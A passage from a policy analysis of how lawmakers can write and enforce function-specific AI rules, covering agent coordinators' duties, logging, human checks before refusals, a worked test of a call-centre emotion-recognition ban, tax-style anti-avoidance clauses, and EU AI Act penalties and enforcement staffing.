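| Logs | Larch, Juniper and the tool suppliers | An authority can trace the refusal to the wrong company | The harm has already happened |

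**Duties on the coordinator** suit Larch because it can change how the parts work together. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An inventory can be complete only if the set of tools is limited, so Larch would have to restrict the agent to a catalogue of approved tools, at least for requests that might fall under a listed use. When Larch recognised a credit request, it could either refuse or follow a tested procedure, such as matching an employer's registration number before relying on news about that employer.

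Some requests would be hard to recognise. For example, "Is this customer good for €8,000?" may concern a company, and assessing a company's credit is not a listed use. Larch could have the agent ask whether the customer is a person. Larch should also review the catalogue regularly, because tools that seem minor when added one by one may together allow a new function. CERRE suggests a similar periodic review for small updates to high-risk systems, though it warns of the extra cost.

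It is harder to tell who the coordinator is when one agent engages another. Larch's agent might pass the whole application to a second firm's agent, which would choose its own tools. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents*, point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recognises risks that arise only from interactions between agents, but does not explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible. A drafter could make each coordinator responsible for the agents it engages, much as a builder is responsible for subcontractors. This would not help Juniper if it downloaded free software and ran its own agent, because Juniper would then be the coordinator.

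**Duties to pass on information** work best when the parts stay the same and their suppliers know who uses them. CERRE describes a hospital that connects AI systems from four vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor's update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what they mean, so the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, but if the hospital were notified of the update, it would know to test the alarm again.

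Schnurr distinguishes information that suppliers send unprompted, which suits updates like this one, from information that customers request. He would let customers request more about parts that have more influence on the system's risk. The bank data service would have to explain whether it can miss accounts at other banks, while the calculator's owner would have little to explain. A drafter could require that the agent use tools without a contract only if their purpose, version and known limits are publicly documented. But even good documentation does not let Juniper fix a fault.

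**Checks at the point of action** apply regardless of how many firms supplied the parts. A rule that Juniper may not refuse a loan until an employee has seen the main reasons applies whether the agent used three tools or thirty. The check should be in separate software that the model cannot override. For example, Juniper's email system could hold back any refusal that an employee had not approved. Nannini and colleagues similarly want limits on an agent's permissions to be kept outside the generative model.

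The right place for the check depends on the function. Stopping a payment protects someone whose agent is about to buy the wrong thing, and checking a tax return before the agent files it protects the taxpayer. But a check on payments would not help the warehouse worker, because a refused loan involves no payment. In hiring, a check before the employer signs a contract would miss everyone the agent had rejected. For decisions about people, the check has to come before refusals as well as acceptances.

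Checking every step would be impractical. If Juniper handled 20 applications a day and the agent took 15 steps on each, an employee would have to approve 300 steps, which would take five hours at a minute each. Checking only the final decisions, at five minutes each, would take 100 minutes and leave time to open the news report. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same objection to sending every action to a human reviewer, which would technically meet the Act's oversight requirement but defeat its purpose.

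*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission forum, argues that firms must nevertheless show oversight for each action, because a series of harmless-looking steps can cause harm. Firms can meet both concerns by having software record every step and people review only the consequential ones.

**Logs** let an authority find out afterwards what the agent did. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control. Schnurr notes that a provider usually can't see the logs of services it reaches over the internet. In the loan case, Juniper has the conversation, Larch has the list of tool calls, and the search company may have a record of the results. If Larch attached the same reference number to every call, an authority could match these records and discover that the refusal relied on news about another company.

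Such logs could spread the applicant's financial details among several firms. To limit this, the tool suppliers could keep only the reference number, the time and their software version, and Larch could keep the content that explained the recommendation. The search company would also need to record which pages it returned, because the same search may give different results a month later.

The Act's logging duty applies only to high-risk systems. In the email case no firm had classified the agent as high-risk, yet an authority might need its logs to prove that a credit assessment had taken place. A drafter should therefore require basic logs for any agent that a business allows to send messages, make payments or file documents on its behalf. Larch would then have to keep logs whether or not it had excluded credit decisions, and Juniper could not avoid the duty by giving the agent a vague instruction.

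## Testing a draft rule and enforcing it

If New York City's drafters had tested their draft against a few redesigned hiring tools, they would have noticed that an employer could escape the rule by giving a tool's score slightly less weight. Such a test needs an inspector from the authority that will enforce the rule and some people who did not write it. The most useful outsiders are an engineer and someone who sells such products.

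1. The drafter describes the harm in one sentence, without naming a technology.
2. The engineer and the seller change the product in as many ways as they can while the harm stays the same.
3. Two lawyers separately decide whether the text covers each version. If they disagree, the wording is unclear.
4. The inspector lists the evidence needed to prove each answer, and says whether the authority could obtain it.
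5. The drafter changes the wording, and everyone repeats the exercise with harmless products added.

### Six versions of one product

Suppose a legislature wants to stop call centres from monitoring their workers' feelings and drafts this rule: "A call centre may not use an AI system whose main purpose is to recognise its workers' emotions from their voices." The draft is narrower than the AI Act, which already prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

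Maple, an invented call centre, wants a weekly list of workers who sound irritated. Its supervisors get that list in all six versions.

| What Maple uses | Does the draft apply? | Evidence an inspector needs | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call-recording suite with an emotion score as a minor feature | No, because the suite has another main purpose | The suite's settings and the supervisors' screens | "use AI to infer", with no mention of a main purpose |
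| A product that scores "attitude" or "vocal energy" | Disputed | The labels on the training data, and a test with recorded voices | "emotion, mood or attitude, whatever name the result has" |
| Three modules that measure the voice, score the measurements and display the result | Disputed, because no module does the whole job | A record of the data that passes between the modules | "parts that work together count as one system" |
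| A report from an outside firm that analyses Maple's recordings | No, if only the outside firm uses the system | The contract, invoices and file transfers | "or obtain or act on such an inference" |
| Software that analyses transcripts, typing or webcam video | No for typing and video, disputed for transcripts | The data that the software takes in | "voice, words, face or movements" |
| A general assistant that Maple tells to rate its recordings | No, because the assistant has another main purpose | Maple's instructions to the assistant and its account records | "use AI to infer", as for the suite |

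Deleting "main purpose" resolves the cases of both the recording suite and the general assistant, because the ban then depends on what Maple does with a product. The ban still doesn't cover suppliers, whereas the EU's ban on sexual images, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), does, including suppliers that fail to guard against a foreseeable result. Copying that safeguard requirement would go too far here. Any assistant that accepts recordings can probably guess a speaker's mood, so every supplier of one would have to guard against a request that is often harmless outside a workplace. It would be enough to ban supplying products intended for monitoring workers' emotions.

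Whether the draft covers the renamed product depends on what the score measures. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition by referring to attitudes instead of emotions, so software that detects an "angry attitude" in a voice is covered. The rules do not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, or a raised voice on its own. An inspector could test the software with recordings of actors reading the same script calmly and then angrily, adjusted to the same loudness. If the "vocal energy" scores differ consistently, the product measures more than volume. If they don't, the inspector should read the supervisors' training slides, because the Commission counts a raised voice once somebody uses it to infer emotion.

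The sentence about connected parts brings Maple's three modules under the ban, much as paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft does for high-risk systems. It doesn't have to affect the firm that makes the scoring module, which may sell the same program to factories to spot faulty motors.

The outside firm is harder to deal with because it may return only ten names under the heading "needs coaching", and Maple could then truthfully say that it had never seen an emotion score. The rule should therefore require Maple to obtain a written statement of the data and criteria behind any such list.

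Changing the input is substitution, like Veritone Track's use of clothing instead of faces. The Commission treats typing rhythm, facial expressions and posture as biometric data, but not typed text. A transcript falls somewhere between, since software makes it from a voice but keeps only the words. It is probably a poorer guide to mood, because "as I said before" reads the same whether the speaker was patient or furious. But a worker on the list would face the same conversation with a supervisor, so the repaired rule includes words:

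> A call centre may not use AI to infer a worker's emotion, mood or attitude from the worker's voice, words, face or movements, whatever the result is called. It also may not obtain or act on such an inference from anyone else. Parts that work together count as one system.

### Innocent products under the repaired rule

The longer text covers some products that nobody wanted to ban. An email assistant infers an attitude from words when it warns a worker that a reply sounds curt, and so does a program that summarises a written complaint and reports that the worker is upset. The drafter could exempt comments on a draft message that only its author sees, and summaries of what workers say about their own feelings.

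Software that analyses customers' voices is harder to classify. The Commission's draft lists it as high-risk, not prohibited. But if a call centre records the customer and the worker on one track, the software may also score the worker. The rule could allow the software provided it removes the worker's side of the call before the analysis.

An emergency call centre might want to detect severe stress in its staff. An exception for health would allow this, but a vendor could then rename its irritation score a "stress check". Restricting who sees the results is safer than relying on the product's label. If only an occupational doctor sees them, Maple's supervisors cannot use them to make their list.

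The exceptions need the same test as the ban. If the email assistant stored its comments, a supervisor could later count how often each worker had sounded curt. The exception should therefore cover only comments the software does not store.

### When a precise definition is worth its gaps

The legislature could instead forbid call centres to "intrude unreasonably on their workers' feelings". Lawyers call such a text a standard, because a court decides what it requires after the event, whereas a rule settles most of that in advance. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule is harder to write because the legislature has to work out the answers beforehand, but a standard is harder to apply because companies have to predict what it requires and courts have to decide. A rule is therefore usually the better choice when the same question comes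 up often, and a standard when cases are rare and differ widely.

Suppose the precise ban costs €250,000 more to prepare than the vague one but saves each affected company €2,500 in legal advice. It breaks even at 100 companies. With 1,000 companies it saves €2.25 million overall, so it is worth having unless its gaps cause more than €2.25 million in additional harm.

Kaplow also distinguishes precision from simplicity. A detailed rule can fit the harm as closely as a standard does, but it gives companies more to read. The bigger risk for a drafter is a short rule like the original ban, which looked precise but missed most of Maple's options.

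Many call centres will ask the same questions about the same few products, which favours a definition. Contrived arrangements are rarer and harder to predict, so a standard suits them better. Tax law combines definitions and standards in roughly this way.

### General anti-avoidance rules

According to an IMF technical note, a general anti-avoidance rule typically strikes down otherwise lawful practices because they undermine the intention of the tax law. *Designing a General Anti-Abuse Rule* argues that a modern tax system needs such a rule because specific legislation will not catch every abuse. It proposes reserving the rule for egregious cases and adding protections for taxpayers.

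The United Kingdom's version dates from 2013 and has two tests, which Murray (2020) quotes in the *British Tax Review*. First, it must be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangement. Second, the arrangement must be abusive, meaning it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions.

The repetition of "reasonable" protects taxpayers. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has to show that nobody could reasonably consider an arrangement reasonable, not just argue that it was unreasonable. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's general anti-abuse rule* confirms that HMRC bears the burden of proof. The original 2011 proposal spared any arrangement that could reasonably be regarded as a reasonable choice under the tax acts. But *The draft GAAR* (2012), by the law firm Clifford Chance, warned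 that the government's version might move towards a more intrusive rule unless the government strengthened the wording.

The rule does catch some schemes. AAT Comment reports that contrived arrangements in which companies rewarded key employees with gold bullion failed the test. It also notes a 60% penalty for arrangements made since September 2016, so someone who avoided £100,000 in tax would owe the tax plus £60,000.

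A general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) creates uncertainty because a taxpayer can comply with every specific provision and still lose. To reduce this uncertainty in Britain, HMRC publishes worked examples of abusive and non-abusive arrangements, and an advisory panel approves that guidance and gives opinions on individual cases. According to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, three panel members consider each case, normally within 60 days of receiving all the material. HMRC needs a panel opinion before it can penalise those who enable abusive schemes (GAAR Advisory Panel terms of reference, 2018).

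These protections have limits. HMRC itself appoints the panel's members, according to its *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* page, and Murray argues that later measures bypass crucial safeguards in the rule.

An AI law could adapt the two tests in a clause that lets an authority treat an arrangement as covered if avoiding the law was one of its main purposes and nobody could reasonably regard its design as reasonable, given the law's aim. The clause would probably apply if, a month after the original ban took effect, Maple's vendor moved its scoring program to a new sister company that had no other customers and sent back the same list. It would not apply to a vendor that had analysed transcripts for years, even though the original ban might not cover transcripts and the workers would be no better off.

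The second test is hard to meet for software, because an engineer can give a sensible reason for almost any division into modules. The clause can therefore supplement a good definition but not replace it. It should also be a separate requirement, not one of two alternatives as in the American export provision on built-in parts. To limit uncertainty, the authority could fine a company for past conduct only if the arrangement closely resembled a published example, and otherwise apply its decision only to future conduct.

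### Penalties for misclassification

Article 80 of the AI Act separates correction from punishment. In the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, an authority evaluates a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think that the provider wrongly claimed the exemption for minor tasks, known as the filter. The authority must apply the Commission's guidelines as well as the Act, so the guidelines will influence its evaluation even though they are not binding. If the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline.

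The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority proves that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. The authority therefore has to prove motive only to fine a provider that corrected the fault in time, and people affected by the system get protection either way.

Article 80 has a gap: it applies only when the provider relied on the filter. Cedar excluded every high-risk use from its assistant's documents and never claimed the filter. An authority could still evaluate the assistant under Article 79, but only if it had sufficient reason to think the assistant presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Legislators could close the gap by applying Article 80 to any decision that a system is not high-risk.

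Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a prohibition, such as the one on emotion recognition at work, and at €15 million or 3% for breaching a provider's high-risk duties. Each cap is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small vendor with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk at most €1.4 million for a prohibited system and €600,000 for a misclassified high-risk one.

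Such a fine may not deter a company that doubts it will be caught. Suppose the vendor saves €200,000 by misclassifying its product and has a one-in-ten chance of detection. Even the maximum fine of €600,000 would cost it only €60,000 on average. To cancel the expected gain, the fine would have to reach €2 million, more than three times what the Act allows. Otherwise, the authority would need to catch one such vendor in three and impose the maximum fine each time.

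### Signs that should prompt an inquiry

An authority is more likely to catch avoidance if it first inspects products that show signs of it. The easiest sign to check is marketing that contradicts the technical documents. If a vendor's technical file describes a tool for measuring audio quality, but its sales slides advertise it as a way to find irritable workers, the inspector already has a first piece of evidence. Inspectors should keep dated copies of the marketing, since a vendor can rewrite a web page in minutes.

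A product just under a threshold also deserves attention, but a single case may be a coincidence or a lawful design choice, so a cluster is more informative. Suppose the ban exempted call centres with fewer than 50 workers, and a register showed 60 centres with 45 to 49 workers but only 12 with 50 to 54. Some companies might have stopped hiring, which the law allows. Others might have split one centre in two on paper. To detect this, an inspector could check whether neighbouring centres shared supervisors and telephone lines.

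The third sign is a part that has no use on its own. If a module turns voices into numbers that only one scoring program can read, the inspector should ask who else buys it and why its maker sells it separately. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the maker has just launched the module and has only one customer so far.

Insiders can reveal what these checks will not, such as what engineers called a score before the sales department renamed it. AI Frontiers recommends that the United States let people report export violations anonymously and reward those who expose them with money from the penalties. The AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority and applies the EU's whistleblower protections, but those provisions offer no reward.

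### Staff and access

The workload and budget of BIS, the American export control agency, give one measure of what enforcement requires. The agency's head told Congress in July that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* gives the agency's total funding for 2026, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports the total it requested for 2027.

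| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions had already grown from 403 to 585 over 12 years, but that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Kessler also reported that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large settlements can cause a jump like that, so the total is weak evidence of how many violations BIS misses.

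The mix of staff matters as much as the number. The request includes 370 more enforcement positions and 38 for engineers and other technical experts. An authority for function-specific AI rules would need a higher share of engineers than that, because much of the evidence about Maple comes from running software or tracing its data. If examining one product took two people 15 working days each, a team of 20 could examine about 130 products a year.

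Inspectors also need access to the product. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain how it works, retain documents and admit inspectors to its premises. The Office can also appoint outside experts and recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day.

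National authorities supervise most other systems. If an authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission must report on national authorities' money, equipment and staff by August 2028, eight months after the rules for listed uses start to apply. If the authorities are too small at first, their results probably won't show it by then, so they should record from the start how many leads they leave unexamined.

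### The cost of overlapping rules

A broad rule also burdens companies that do no harm, especially small ones. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, drew on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 participants. Most interviewees supported the AI Act's aims. The companies struggled most with the Act's overlap with other EU laws, which sometimes define the same term differently or require separate reports on the same incident. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with risk management rules it already followed.

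Some companies said they avoided high-risk products, even when they lost business as a result. The chief executive of a health technology firm said a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer on the first day, alongside its chief technology officer. If meeting the rules costs €100,000, that is 10% of revenue for a company with €1 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with €100 million. Interviewees also saw customers turning to large providers, whom they assumed were more likely to comply.

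Weak enforcement adds to the disadvantage. One interviewee complained that companies that took the Act seriously spent heavily on compliance, while others ignored it because no enforcement authorities existed yet. Civil society groups feared that the filter would let providers misclassify products strategically.

Hacker and colleagues chose their interviewees to cover a range of views, so the study can identify kinds of burden but not how common they are. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so the companies were partly describing what they expected. Still, the companies' complaint about duplication is specific enough to act on. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where EU product legislation already gives equal protection. That helps makers of regulated products but not N26, because credit scoring is high-risk as one of the Act's listed uses.

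One small legal technology company asked for a table showing where meeting a duty under one law also satisfies another. The drafter of the call centre ban could ask the smallest vendor in the test group which documents it already prepares for data protection law, then publish such a table with the rule. Vendors could then use the same document to comply with both laws. This would save work without removing a protection, which matters because some civil society groups suspect that "simplification" is often a pretext for dismantling the rules.
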